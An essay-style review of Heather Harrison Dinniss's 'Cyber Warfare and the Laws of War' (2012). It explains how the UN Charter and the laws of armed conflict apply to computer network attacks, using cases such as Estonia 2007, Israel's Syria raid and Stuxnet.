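# Heather Harrison Dinniss's "Cyber Warfare and the Laws of War" (2012)

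## What is the book, and which legal questions does it ask?

*Cyber Warfare and the Laws of War* is a 360-page monograph by the international lawyer Heather Harrison Dinniss, published by Cambridge University Press in July 2012. She asks how the existing law on going to war, and on fighting one, applies to attacks made through computer networks. States wrote most of that law with soldiers, ships and aircraft in mind, long before anyone could damage a power station with a computer, and some lawyers had argued that only a new treaty would be enough. Harrison Dinniss thinks the old rules will mostly work, provided lawyers go back to the reasons behind them.

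### Two bodies of law

Jus ad bellum is the law on when a state may resort to force, and jus in bello is the law on how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists. Jus in bello is also called the "law of armed conflict" or "international humanitarian law". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) stresses that it applies to all warring parties, whatever their reasons for fighting.

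The main text for jus ad bellum is the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against one another's territory or independence. There are two exceptions. A state may defend itself against an "armed attack" under Article 51, and the Security Council may authorise force. On the usual reading, an armed attack is more serious than a mere use of force, so a state can suffer illegal force and still have no right to respond with force.

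Jus in bello has more sources. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the victims of war, whom Crimes of War's *Jus ad Bellum / Jus in Bello* lists in order as the sick and wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I of 1977 matters most for the choice of targets in wars between states. Its basic rule, distinction, requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. Many objects, such as power grids and telephone networks, serve both soldiers and civilians, and lawyers call these dual-use. Even when the target is lawful, the attacker must take precautions to spare civilians, such as verifying what the target is, and must not attack if the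 expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage.

The words "attack" and "proportionality" cause confusion because the two bodies of law use them differently. In Additional Protocol I, an "attack" is any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. This differs from an "armed attack" in the Charter. In targeting, "proportionality" is the ban on excessive civilian harm just described, while in self-defence it limits a state to the force it needs to repel the attack.

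The ICRC's casebook gives a practical reason for keeping jus ad bellum separate from jus in bello: states at war never agree on who the aggressor is. If the aggressor's people lost their protection, each side would withhold it from the other. A state that starts an illegal war by corrupting the software of an enemy radar therefore breaks the UN Charter, even though the radar is a lawful target. The victim may have the right to fight back, but it still breaks jus in bello if it wipes the records a hospital needs to treat its patients. The strict separation is fairly recent, despite the Latin terms. According to the ICRC's *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, the two terms became common in legal writing only about a decade after the Second World War.

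### What counts as a computer network attack

The book grew out of Harrison Dinniss's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *The Status and Use of Computer Network Attacks in International Humanitarian Law* (2008). The thesis took its central definition from the US Department of Defense, which defines a computer network attack as an operation through computer networks to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information in computers or networks, or the computers and networks themselves.

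This definition covers more than damage to files. In computing, "information" means any data that reduces uncertainty about the state of a system, so it includes a machine's operating code and automated processes as well as the documents stored on it. Some lawyers objected to the definition, among them Yoram Dinstein, a leading writer on self-defence. In her 2008 thesis, Harrison Dinniss attributes such objections mostly to a narrow reading of "information". The book's index lists the same discussion at pages 4 and 5.

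Altering the code that runs a machine alters what the machine does, and the resulting harm can occur far from any computer. In March 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory broke into a replica of a power plant's control system and changed the operating cycle of a generator, which shook out of control and was wrecked. In Queensland in 2000, a disgruntled former employee, Vitek Boden, got into the control system of a water and sewage plant 46 times over two months and dumped sludge into rivers and parks. The first case was an experiment and the second a crime, so they are evidence that such attacks are technically possible, but not that armies can reliably carry them out.

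Her opening example is less reliable. She compares the Dambusters raid of 1943, in which the British lost eight bomber crews breaching German dams, with the story of a twelve-year-old who hacked into the controls of the Roosevelt Dam in Arizona. She had already conceded, in a footnote to her 2008 thesis, that the year, the severity of the break-in and the hacker's age are all in dispute.

Electronic warfare is closely related to computer network attack, but it works by electromagnetic energy, such as jamming a radar or burning out circuits with a pulse. It can destroy a network without using code. Israel's air raid of 6 September 2007 on a suspected nuclear site in Syria seems to have combined the two methods. According to the press reports that Harrison Dinniss relies on, the Israelis jammed Syrian air defences and hit the site with precision missiles. They also hacked into the air defence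 network so that their aircraft could pass unseen, which was the only part of the raid that counts as a computer network attack.

Espionage, which the American military calls "computer network exploitation", falls outside the definition because a spy who copies files and leaves has not disrupted, denied, degraded or destroyed anything. The distinction is small in practice, since an intruder who can read a file can often delete it. Harrison Dinniss discusses spies in her chapter on who may take part in a conflict. Later in the book, she asks whether copying digital works without permission in wartime could amount to theft or pillage.

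### From thesis to book

When the book appeared, Harrison Dinniss was a postdoctoral fellow at the Swedish National Defence College's centre for international law. She had earlier taught at the LSE and the School of Oriental and African Studies in London. Christopher Greenwood, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, supervised her thesis, and Christine Chinkin stood in during his sabbatical. In her acknowledgements she thanks Greenwood for keeping her alert to "the danger of being too technical at the expense of the law". Michael Schmitt, one of the thesis examiners, commented on the text for publication.

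The book is part of Cambridge Studies in International and Comparative Law, a series founded in 1946. When the book came out, the series' general editors were James Crawford and John Bell, both law professors at Cambridge. Two library catalogues list the book as number 92 in the series.

The two contents lists show how she reworked the material. Nine chapters became eight because she moved cultural property from its own chapter into the one on special protection. A case study of religion on the web is no longer listed. Proportionality in targeting, previously one item among the precautions, has its own section in the book, with subsections on knock-on effects and dual-use systems. She also added a section on self-defence against non-state actors such as terrorist groups (pp. 95–99).

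When Harrison Dinniss submitted her thesis in September 2008, there were very few public examples of cyber warfare to work from. By 2012, she remarks in the acknowledgements, the media seemed full of reports of cyber warfare, "some worthy of the title, many not". The book discusses Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, in seven of its eight chapters, according to the index. It also covers Egypt's shutdown of communications during the Arab Spring and the attacks on Georgian websites during the war with Russia in August 2008.

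After an introductory chapter on how society and armed forces are changing, Part I takes up jus ad bellum. Chapter 2 asks when a computer network attack is a use of force, and chapter 3 when it is an armed attack and what the victim may do about it. Part II, on jus in bello, is about twice as long:

- Chapter 4: when the law of armed conflict applies to such attacks at all.
- Chapter 5: who may take part, from soldiers and civilian contractors to mercenaries and child soldiers.
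- Chapter 6: targeting and precautions.
- Chapter 7: things with special protection, including the environment, cultural property, dams, nuclear plants and hospitals.
- Chapter 8: weapons, deception, and the seizure or destruction of property.

Neutrality, the law on states that stay out of a war, has no chapter.

### New laws for old?

Harrison Dinniss explains under this heading, which appears in both the thesis and the book, why she sees no need for a new treaty. Two American articles had recently argued for one, and they differ from each other more than her reply suggests.

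Davis Brown's *A Proposal for an International Convention To Regulate the Use of Information* (2006) ends with a complete draft convention. Brown admits that jus in bello has adapted to new means of warfare "remarkably well", and notes that armed forces applied the rules of land warfare to the air with relative ease. But he sees a problem because the general principles govern force everywhere, whereas "Cyberspace is nowhere". He wants one unambiguous standard that every state recognises. The history of earlier treaties he gives is not encouraging. After the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteriological warfare, states took nearly fifty years to agree a total ban on biological weapons and another twenty to agree one on chemical weapons, and the rules drafted for air warfare after the First World War never took effect.

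In *Why States Need an International Law for Information Operations* (2007), Duncan Hollis accepts that the law of war already applies to these operations by analogy, but argues that it fits them badly. His argument does not depend on cyberspace being exceptional. In a 2008 summary on the law blog Opinio Juris, he warns that two armies may read the same rule differently, so that one does something it believes is permitted and the other escalates. A commander unsure of the law may also avoid a network operation that would have done less harm than conventional weapons. Hollis adds that the existing rules barely cover non-state actors, and that where the laws of war do not apply, a complicated mix of other international and foreign law does. He does not propose specific rules.

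In her 2008 thesis, she first answers that cyberspace is not separate from the real world, because people still act from physical places and even wireless and virtual networks need hardware. States have not treated the internet as a separate place in other areas of law either. She then argues that the general principles address the nature of war, which has not changed. War remains organised violence for political ends, and human life is still the main thing to protect. She cites the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states agreed that the only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces.

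Harrison Dinniss also relies on the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and protects people under the principles of humanity and the public conscience where no treaty rule covers their case. She writes that its drafters had exactly this kind of situation in mind. That is a generous reading, since their immediate dispute was about civilians who resist an occupying army, but the wording is broad enough for her purpose.

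All this answers Brown's slogan well. It works less well against Hollis, who could accept everything Harrison Dinniss says about cables and hardware and still point out that two armies read the rules differently. Her better reply to him comes in a passage about the internet scholar Raymond Ku, who had argued that lawyers must settle the conflicts and ambiguities in old rules before they can apply them consistently to cyberspace. She answers that this may suit domestic law, but that international law often works because of its ambiguities, since states sometimes agree on a text only when each can read it in its own way. If she is right, a new convention would probably have ambiguities of its own, and the risk of escalation that worries Hollis would remain.

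Harrison Dinniss's one large concession is that the information revolution may have changed what societies value, and so what the law ought to protect. Her example is property. In 1999 New Zealand's Court of Appeal held that a fraudulent electronic transfer of money was not theft, because the money was not a tangible thing that anyone could steal, and the legislature had to amend the Crimes Act. The drafters of the laws of war also had tangible things in mind when they protected civilian property. So lawyers have to ask why civilian property deserves protection, and whether the same reasons apply to data.

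This is a little hard to reconcile with her confidence in the existing law. In the thesis she holds that the principles are constant but their exact content depends on the values of "the society affected". Two enemies may value data very differently, yet jus in bello has to give both the same rules. Her one limit on reinterpretation is that any reading of the law that suits computers must keep working in much of the world, where war is still "brutal, physical and violently immediate".

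Harrison Dinniss calls her method a hybrid, though it leans towards positivism, the view that law is what states have accepted through treaties and custom. She tries to separate the law as it stands from the law as it ought to be. Where a rule does not fit the technology, she reasons from the general principle behind it, citing Judge Rosalyn Higgins's dissent in the 1996 *Nuclear Weapons* case, where Higgins wrote that applying broad principles to specific situations is a judge's job. She allows policy arguments only where the law lacks detail, and even then she ties them to principles already in the treaties. She limits herself this way because individuals can be prosecuted for breaking these rules, and nobody should stand trial for a crime that a scholar has read into the law afterwards.

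The book's factual material is more limited than its legal material. Harrison Dinniss had no security clearance, and states keep most of their tools for cyber attacks secret. She therefore relies largely on peacetime incidents, many of them American, and on hypothetical attacks whose feasibility she checked with computer engineers.

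## When is a computer attack a use of force, and when may a state fight back?

The UN Charter does not define "force", so Harrison Dinniss must decide what the word means before asking whether a computer attack qualifies. She argues that it means only armed force. She set out the reasoning in her 2008 thesis, and chapter 2 of the book keeps the same headings in the same order.

### Why "force" means armed force

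She reads "force" in Article 2(4) of the Charter as armed force, partly because of how the Charter uses the word elsewhere. It appears without an adjective in only one other article, 44, which covers what the Security Council must do once it "has decided to use force" and wants troops from a state that has no seat on the Council. Article 44 comes shortly after Article 41, which lists measures "not involving the use of armed force", and Article 42, which provides for action by air, sea or land forces. The force in Article 44 must therefore be armed, and she takes the word to mean the same in Article 2(4). The preamble also refers only to "armed force".

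She mentions only in a footnote to the thesis that Article 41 also matters for computer attacks. Its list of non-armed measures includes interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", so a state that only cuts another's communications, by computer or otherwise, is probably not using force.

The drafting history also supports limiting the ban to armed force, though less firmly than one might expect. In 1945 Brazil proposed extending the ban to "economic measures" and lost by 26 votes to 2. But the lawyer David Harris has pointed out that the delegates may have thought the existing wording already covered economic pressure. Harrison Dinniss agrees with the writers who conclude that Western states would accept a ban only on armed force. When states negotiated a declaration on friendly relations in 1970, they put economic and political coercion under a separate rule, the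 duty not to intervene in another state's affairs.

James Green, in *The Regulation of Cyber Warfare under the Jus ad Bellum*, compares her reading of Article 44 with the opposite one, that drafters who wrote "armed force" in some places and "force" in another may have meant something wider by "force". He finds the textual arguments inconclusive, but reaches the same conclusion as she does from the drafting history and later state practice.

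### Rival tests

This excludes embargoes, but leaves open whether malicious code can be armed force. In 1963 Ian Brownlie faced a similar problem with chemical and biological weapons, which kill without blast or heat. He counted them as force because people call them weapons, and because armies use them "for the destruction of life and property". Harrison Dinniss gives little weight to the first reason, since politicians now use the language of war loosely, as when they declare war on drugs or poverty. She finds the second more convincing, but thinks a test based purely on results would also cover economic coercion. Long, comprehensive sanctions like those imposed on Iraq can do as much harm as bombing, yet states do not treat them as breaches of Article 2(4).

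Yoram Dinstein's test is open to the same objection. He judges an armed attack by "the violent consequences of the action taken". If a chain of cause and effect leads from the attack to those consequences, he argues, it makes no difference whether the attacker used a computer server or an artillery battery.

Michael Schmitt's test, from a 1999 article, is more elaborate. He thinks that states care about consequences, but that consequences are hard to judge, so the Charter's drafters banned armed force as a convenient shorthand for the worst of them. To decide whether a computer attack belongs in that class, he looks at six factors:

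- Severity: how much damage the attack does.
- Immediacy: how soon the consequences appear.
- Directness: how closely the attack and the harm are connected.
- Invasiveness: how far the act intrudes into the target state.
- Measurability: how easily one can establish the extent of the damage.
- Presumptive legitimacy: whether acts of this kind are normally lawful.

Harrison Dinniss objects that the results of computer attacks vary so much that placing one on a scale of consequences can be a "Sisyphean task". That is fair, since Schmitt's list does not settle how to weigh severe damage against, say, a very indirect cause. Her other objection, that consequences cannot be the only criteria, is less fair to Schmitt, because invasiveness and presumptive legitimacy are not really about consequences. They help to separate a bombing from an embargo, which a state is usually free to impose.

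She also distrusts the school of thought behind his approach, whose members, including Myres McDougal and Michael Reisman, judge coercion by whether it supports or undermines world order. She agrees with Olivier Corten that this leaves the judgment entirely to the interpreter, so no state could know in advance whether its conduct was lawful.

### What sets computer attacks apart

The thesis identifies four features that distinguish these attacks from conventional ones: indirectness, intangibility, locus and result.

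Many computer attacks are indirect, doing harm only when someone or something else acts, as when a missile follows a false satellite signal. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that supplying rebels with weapons could be a use of force but that merely giving them money was not. An indirect attack can therefore still fall under Article 2(4). But those rebels used ordinary weapons, so Dinniss concludes that much will depend on the causal link between what the state did and the physical harm.

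In a computer attack, the target, the weapon and the damage can each be intangible, and the weapon worries Harrison Dinniss least. A wrench can be a tool or a murder weapon depending on how someone uses it, and malicious code is "an almost pure expression of the intent of the attacker". Treating data as a target is harder, because the older tests assume that an attack destroys something physical.

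By "locus" she means the argument that a computer attack crosses no border, or happens in a cyberspace beyond the reach of the law. She replies that force does not require a border crossing. For example, a government that attacks a visiting foreign minister uses force on its own soil. The cyberspace argument fails because, as she pointed out earlier, networks need hardware. This is true even if the server is in a third country, as when East Timor's website ran on servers in Ireland.

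A computer attack can cause anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe, and the attacker may not know which to expect. By one estimate, 95 per cent of American military communications in 1995 travelled over civilian networks, so an attack on a command centre might disable equipment in a hospital.

Harrison Dinniss concludes that a computer network attack is a use of force if it leads, directly or indirectly, to physical destruction, injury or death. The physical results must be foreseeable and more than minimal. An attack that affects only information is not a use of force, though it may still be unlawful interference in another state's affairs. The book's index lists "physical consequences" at page 74 (the end of chapter 2) and in the closing remarks.

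### The altered blood types

One of her own examples is a difficult case for this test. Before any fighting starts, a state alters the blood types in the medical records of enemy soldiers at a staging ground, and some of them die after receiving the wrong blood. This is plainly force under Dinstein's approach. In the thesis, she accepts that the chain of causation is clear, but her "gut instinct" is that Article 2(4) cannot properly cover such a case.

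Dinniss has difficulty explaining why she thinks the tampering is unlikely to be force. The delay is not the reason, because a state that lays mines may be using force long before a ship hits one. She adds that damage to a database is not enough on its own, but that covers only cases where nobody dies. Her best explanation, in her discussion of indirectness, is that the later act, a transfusion, is not itself force.

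Yet her conclusion a few pages later seems to make falsifying soldiers' blood types a use of force, because their deaths are an indirect but foreseeable physical result. The doctor who gives the transfusion is only following the false record, which weakens any argument that the cause is too remote. It seems better to give up the instinct that this isn't force, since few people would hesitate to call it force if enemy agents had poisoned the blood itself.

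Her test is probably also open to her own objection to tests based purely on results, since it is based only on results and she says that the weapon requirement is losing its relevance. An embargo that foreseeably causes deaths from a lack of medicine would meet the test if she did not limit it to computer network attacks. She could defend that limit by saying that an embargo withholds trade, whereas a computer attack interferes with the victim's own systems. That defense is sensible, but it brings back something very like Schmitt's criteria of invasiveness and presumptive legitimacy.

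### Armed attack

The rule that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks comes from *Nicaragua*. The Court used an operation's "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from "a mere frontier incident". It found that supplying weapons to rebels might be a use of force but was not an armed attack.

Many lawyers dislike the resulting gap. John Hargrove saw no logic in forbidding a state to defend itself against unlawful force, and Rosalyn Higgins thought the rule of proportionality could deal with any risk of escalation. Schmitt defends the gap, arguing that the Charter's main purpose is peace, which favours a broad ban on force with narrow exceptions. Harrison Dinniss accepts the gap as settled law but admits that nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie.

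A computer attack that kills and destroys on the scale of a conventional one would qualify as an armed attack. In 1999, lawyers at the US Department of Defense imagined an attack that shut down air traffic control, banks and public utilities and opened the floodgates of several dams. They thought that perhaps nobody would dispute the victim's right to call it an armed attack. Harrison Dinniss objects that they did not consider the effects separately. The flooding alone would probably be an armed attack, but on her approach a banking failure alone would not. She also rejects Walter Sharp's view that any intrusion into systems critical to national security is an armed attack, since states have treated such intrusions as espionage.

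An enemy might instead launch a long series of smaller attacks, such as blackouts one week and a virus the next. Britain, Israel and the United States have all claimed a right to respond to a series of minor incidents as if they were one armed attack. The Security Council rejected these claims because the responses were excessive or looked like reprisals, but it did not rule out the theory. The International Court of Justice has also left open whether small incidents might "collectively" amount to an armed attack. Dinniss says only that if the theory gains acceptance, it will apply to computer attacks as well. She compares an attack from thousands of hijacked computers to a wave of bombers, which counts as one attack even without the theory because a single controller directs all the computers.

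### Acting before the blow

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before an armed attack begins. Those who say it may not rely on the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51. Others rely on the article's reference to an "inherent" right, which they take to include the older right to forestall an imminent attack. Harrison Dinniss agrees with the second group. She points out that many states tolerated Israel's strike on Egypt's air force in 1967 but condemned its bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, mostly because Israel had not shown that an attack was imminent. She rejects the Bush administration's wider claim that it could strike at threats that were still uncertain.

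Schmitt has a test for a computer attack that is not an armed attack in itself but may be the prelude to one. The victim may use force if all of the following are true:

1. The computer attack is part of an operation that will culminate in an armed attack.
2. It is an irrevocable step in an attack that is imminent and probably unavoidable.
3. The victim is acting in the last possible window in which it can defend itself effectively.

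A planted backdoor, a hidden way into a computer that an intruder can use later, fails this test. It may be there for spying or sending spam, and even a hostile intruder could wait years before using it.

Harrison Dinniss is less convincing on purely electronic attacks. She thinks a threat to dams or power grids is unlikely to count as imminent, because it is less grave than a nuclear, biological or chemical threat and does not endanger the state's survival. But a threat can be imminent without being that grave. The traditional standard for imminence comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed a single ship that was supplying rebels and did not threaten Britain's survival. The greater obstacle to self-defence before an attack is practical, since a computer attack may take seconds and give no warning.

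### Proof, delay and the choice of response

The victim also has to know who attacked it. An intruder can forge the address that data seems to come from, or work through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers whose owners usually don't know they have been hijacked. In 1999 an attack on the US Department of Transport appeared to come from a server in Maryland run by followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. According to the thesis, the trail led to a computer at the address of China's Ministry of Public Security.

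In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the Court placed the burden of proof on the state that claims self-defence. But self-defence must be necessary to repel an attack, and if the state spends months collecting evidence, there may no longer be an attack to repel. Its response then looks like an armed reprisal, which is illegal. Dinstein warns against applying the time limit too strictly, noting that months passed between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the Security Council's authorisation of force.

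Necessity also requires that peaceful remedies have failed or would be futile. Proportionality in self-defence depends on what it takes to stop the attack, so the victim state need not respond in kind. It could in principle bomb the computers attacking it. Harrison Dinniss thinks this may be lawful but is not necessarily the best response. She prefers a restrictive view of armed attack, partly because attribution is uncertain.

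Below that threshold, a state can take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts permitted in response to another state's wrongdoing. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), the Court required the victim state to direct them at the wrongdoer, first ask it to stop or make amends, and keep them commensurate with the injury. They should also be reversible. Whether they may ever include force is disputed. Judge Bruno Simma would allow limited defensive military action, while Hargrove feared an open-ended exception to Article 2(4).

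Harrison Dinniss thinks computer attacks make good countermeasures because the attacker can often undo them, and she suggests a series of blackouts as an example. Blackouts are a poor example because restoring the power doesn't bring back a patient who died when a ventilator stopped, and because, by her own test, a blackout that foreseeably kills people is a use of force.

The victim state can also turn to the Security Council, which has wide discretion to find a "threat to the peace". Harrison Dinniss thinks a computer attack would qualify if it was grave enough to provoke a forcible response or indicated that more violence would follow. The Council could then order sanctions, cut communications or authorise force. Georgia raised alleged Russian computer attacks at the Council in August 2008, but no member took up the point.

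Attacks by private groups complicate these questions. During the war in Georgia, a Russian-language website offered attack software and a list of targets, so anyone could join in with a few clicks. Harrison Dinniss's thesis had no room for self-defence against non-state actors, but her book has a section on it. The section covers the *Wall* opinion (2004), in which the Court described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state, and the *Armed Activities* judgment (2005), in which it declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could also trigger the right. According to the index, the discussion also includes Israel's 2006 attacks on Lebanon.

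### Estonia, Syria and Stuxnet

The attacks on Estonia in April and May 2007 followed the government's decision to move a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, as Schmitt recounts in *Cyber Operations in International Law*. Attackers flooded Estonian websites with requests until banks, government services and much of the media came to a halt. The thesis puts the cost at tens of millions of euros, but nobody was hurt and no physical property was damaged. Under Dinniss's test, the attacks were therefore not a use of force, and so not an armed attack. Some of the traffic came from Russian government addresses, though Russia denied involvement and outsiders may have hijacked those machines. Estonia's defence minister said that "not a single NATO defence minister" would at that time call a cyber-attack a clear military action.

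Her test matches how states reacted, but under it weeks of national disruption count as less serious in law than the destruction of one generator. Green argues that most such attacks will still breach the rule against intervention, but that states often ignore that rule. Lawyers remain divided about attacks without physical effects, according to Hines's *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks*. *Cyber operations and international law*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reports that some states now argue that a loss of function is enough.

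Israel's intrusion into Syria's air defence network in September 2007 altered only information, so on Harrison Dinniss's test it would not have been force by itself. But it was part of a bombing raid, and she writes in the thesis that Syria could have responded with force if it had discovered the intrusion and the manipulation of its radar beforehand. Schmitt's test supports this, at least once the manipulation had begun and the aircraft were on their way. A foreign presence in the network a month earlier might have been only espionage. The right to respond would have been of little practical use, because the intrusion was meant to keep Syria from noticing the aircraft.

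Stuxnet came to light in 2010, two years after the thesis, and Harrison Dinniss discusses it in both chapters of the book (pp. 37–8, 57 and 81–2). The worm did serious and irreversible damage to uranium-enrichment equipment at Natanz in Iran, as Shahaf notes in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*. Under her 2008 test, the attack was a use of force because its whole purpose was physical destruction. Foltz, in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, describes that conclusion as the emerging consensus.

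It is less clear whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a 2013 study of the law on cyber operations, agreed that it was force but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack, according to Arms Control Law's *Stuxnet an "Act of Force" Against Iran* (2013). The 2008 thesis does not settle the question either. If an armed attack must be relatively large, damage to equipment at one plant may not be enough. Dinstein, however, thinks an armed attack can be small if it is grave enough. The United States and Israel were suspected, but by the time Iran could have gathered proof, it would have had trouble showing that it still needed force to repel an attack.

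Dinniss's test depends heavily on physical damage. If the worm had erased the plant's software and stopped enrichment for just as long without breaking any machines, it would not have counted as force under her test. Haataja and Akhtar-Khavari (2018), in *Stuxnet and international law on the use of force*, criticise this emphasis on physical harm as an "anthropocentric and materialist view of violence".

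## When do the laws of war apply to a computer attack, and what may be targeted?

The rules on targets and prisoners apply only once an "armed conflict" exists, and no treaty defines that term either. Harrison Dinniss therefore begins Part II with this threshold. As before, the detailed reasoning comes from her 2008 thesis.

### When an armed conflict begins

Under the ICRC's commentary on the Geneva Conventions, the first shot across a border can be enough to start an armed conflict, however few the victims. States have often applied a higher threshold. In 1904 a Russian fleet fired on British trawlers near Dogger Bank, mistaking them for Japanese warships, and killed two men. Russia paid compensation and the matter ended there. The United States accepted apologies and compensation after Israel attacked the USS *Liberty* in 1967, killing 34, and after Iraqi missiles killed 37 aboard the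 USS *Stark* in 1987. Yet when Syrian forces shot down and captured a single American pilot in 1983, the United States maintained that this was an armed conflict and that he was a prisoner of war.

Harrison Dinniss concludes that when states decide whether an armed conflict exists, they look mainly at what the other side seems to have intended, and are more willing to recognize one when they have prisoners to protect. She therefore argues that a computer attack can start an armed conflict by itself if a state organ launches it and it is intended to cause, or does cause, physical harm to people or property. An armed group would have to carry out a protracted series of attacks to start one, because in the *Tadić* case (1995) the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal required "protracted armed violence" for conflicts inside a state.

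Michael Schmitt's test is similar but includes any foreseeable harm. Under it, the laws of war would apply to an attack on a large airport's air traffic control but not to one on a university intranet. Harrison Dinniss finds the test mostly convincing, but wants to weigh foreseeability against the attacker's perceived intention. Otherwise a state could no longer plead a genuine mistake, as Russia did after the Dogger Bank shooting. In effect, the victim must perceive an intention to harm, and injury, death, damage or destruction must be foreseeable. Her phrase "or actually causes" is looser and would make the shooting an armed conflict. Perceived intention is also an awkward test for computer attacks, since the victim may not know who the attacker is.

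Other evidence can help show that an attack was deliberate. If missiles hit a ship and investigators find that someone had altered the ship's radar to show the attacking aircraft as friendly, the attacker can hardly claim mistaken identity.

During a conventional war, a computer attack does not have to meet the threshold for armed conflict, because the law already covers every method of fighting. The age of the Geneva Conventions does not exempt computer attacks, since the International Court of Justice rejected that argument for nuclear weapons in 1996. Timing can still matter at the start of a war. Dinniss thinks switching off a country's air defences would not begin an armed conflict, but if bombers followed, lawyers could backdate the conflict to the switch-off.

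### What counts as a military objective

An object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. A weapons system qualifies by nature. A city's wireless network might qualify by location if enemy troops nearby could send their messages over it. Purpose means intended future use, and Yoram Dinstein warns that attackers must rely on the enemy's known intentions rather than a worst-case guess. A civilian network most easily qualifies by use, because launching a computer attack from it counts as a contribution, but it can be targeted only if disabling it would also bring a definite military advantage.

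The ICRC's commentary describes an "object" as something visible and tangible, which seems to exclude software. Harrison Dinniss thinks the commentators only meant to distinguish a thing from an aim, and that a database or program can therefore be a military objective even if it exists only as code. Lawyers have continued to argue about this.

Harrison Dinniss rejects the American view that objects which sustain the enemy's ability to fight are also legitimate targets. The United States cites the cotton that paid for the Confederacy's war. She argues that this reasoning would make almost anything that supports an economy a legitimate target. It would allow China to shut down Taiwan's commercial centre in a war, and would make wartime attacks like those on Estonia's banks and newspapers lawful.

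The advantage must also be military, so a better position in peace talks doesn't count. When the target is a network, the advantage may appear only after the attacker has disabled many parts of it. NATO defended its 1999 bombing of a Belgrade television building as one strike in a wider attack on Yugoslavia's command network. Several states say they judge the advantage from an attack as a whole, which supports NATO's argument. But the station was broadcasting again in just over three hours.

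A dual-use object is a military objective if it meets the legal definition of one, and its civilian uses matter only for proportionality. The law has no separate category for such objects. Dinstein applies this to Iraq's electrical grid in 1991, which powered hospitals and water pumps as well as radar. He considers the grid a military objective and thinks the civilian harm was not excessive. This approach keeps the law simple, but it depends heavily on the proportionality judgment when armies and civilians share most of their networks.

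### Is switching something off an attack?

Most of the rules protecting civilians in Additional Protocol I concern "attacks", meaning acts of violence. Lawyers agree that a computer operation counts as an attack in this sense if it injures civilians or wrecks their property, but they disagree about whether it counts if it only stops something from working.

The ICRC lawyer Knut Dörmann thinks that shutting down an electricity grid without damaging it is an attack. The definition of a military objective lists "neutralization" alongside destruction and capture, so he reasons that an attack doesn't require physical damage. Schmitt disagrees. He thinks an operation is an attack only if it is intended to cause injury, death, damage or destruction, or foreseeably does so. On his view, armed forces may direct other operations at civilian systems.

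Harrison Dinniss agrees with Schmitt about the word "attack" but rejects his conclusion. She also disagrees with Dörmann, pointing out that violence can neutralise things too. An army can deny the enemy a field by mining it, or silence a gun by forcing its crew to take shelter. So the treaty's mention of neutralisation doesn't show that a harmless shutdown is an attack.

Harrison Dinniss argues against Schmitt by relying on Article 48, which requires the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives. Under the ICRC's commentary, military operations include all movements and acts related to hostilities that armed forces undertake. A non-violent computer attack on a civilian object can therefore be illegal if it is connected with the use of physical force. Suppose hackers disable a civilian telephone exchange to cause confusion during an air raid, and the shutdown itself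 hurts nobody. Schmitt would allow this, Dörmann would forbid it as an attack, and Harrison Dinniss would forbid it as part of a military operation.

Schmitt answers that "operations" in Article 48 is shorthand for attacks, and notes that states have long accepted psychological operations aimed at civilians. Harrison Dinniss concedes that his reading is appealing, but objects that it would let armies deliberately target civilian objects by means short of an attack. That would contradict the St Petersburg Declaration's principle that war may aim only at weakening the enemy's forces.

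The commentary by Michael Bothe and his colleagues, which she relies on, supports Schmitt more than she acknowledges. They write that "operations" generally means those likely to cause civilian casualties or damage to civilian objects. Her rule may also forbid little because, as she recognises, a civilian system that an attacker must disable for a raid to succeed may contribute enough to the enemy's defences to be a military objective itself. According to the index, Harrison Dinniss discusses such "gateways" to military objectives on p. 201 of the book.

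Her rule does not seem to cover a shutdown of civilian banks that is unconnected with any physical force, though she lists financial institutions among the things armies may not attack. She also concedes that, anomalously, a state might be free to interfere with a civilian system before a war but not during it.

### Aim, knock-on effects and precautions

An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not or cannot aim it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The Slammer worm of January 2003, for example, generated addresses at random and infected at least 75,000 computers in ten minutes. The thesis treats viruses and worms in general as indiscriminate when what they carry is harmful enough to amount to an attack. That is too broad, because a programmer can confine a virus to chosen addresses, as the thesis says in a footnote. The book's index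 has an entry for viruses with "specific targets" (p. 203), next to pages on Stuxnet.

Proportionality in targeting is harder to apply to computer attacks because so much of the harm is indirect. When coalition forces cut Iraq's electricity in 1991, sewage and water treatment plants lost power too. Christopher Greenwood observed that these indirect effects harmed civilians more than the direct ones did. Schmitt would count every reasonably foreseeable effect, however indirect, and Harrison Dinniss thinks this fits the treaty's reference to harm that an attacker "may expect". American officials reportedly dropped a plan to attack Iraqi financial computers because their network was connected to one in Europe.

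Ruth Wedgwood suggested that attackers might be allowed to do more damage if it was reversible. Harrison Dinniss replies that this would excuse any damage that people could repair after the war. Her reply seems too strong, since an hour without power harms civilians less than a year without it, and a proportionality judgment can take this difference into account.

Attackers must take all "feasible" precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances. For a computer attack, these include mapping the target network to see what else depends on it. The commander needs good intelligence from computer experts but does not have to be one.

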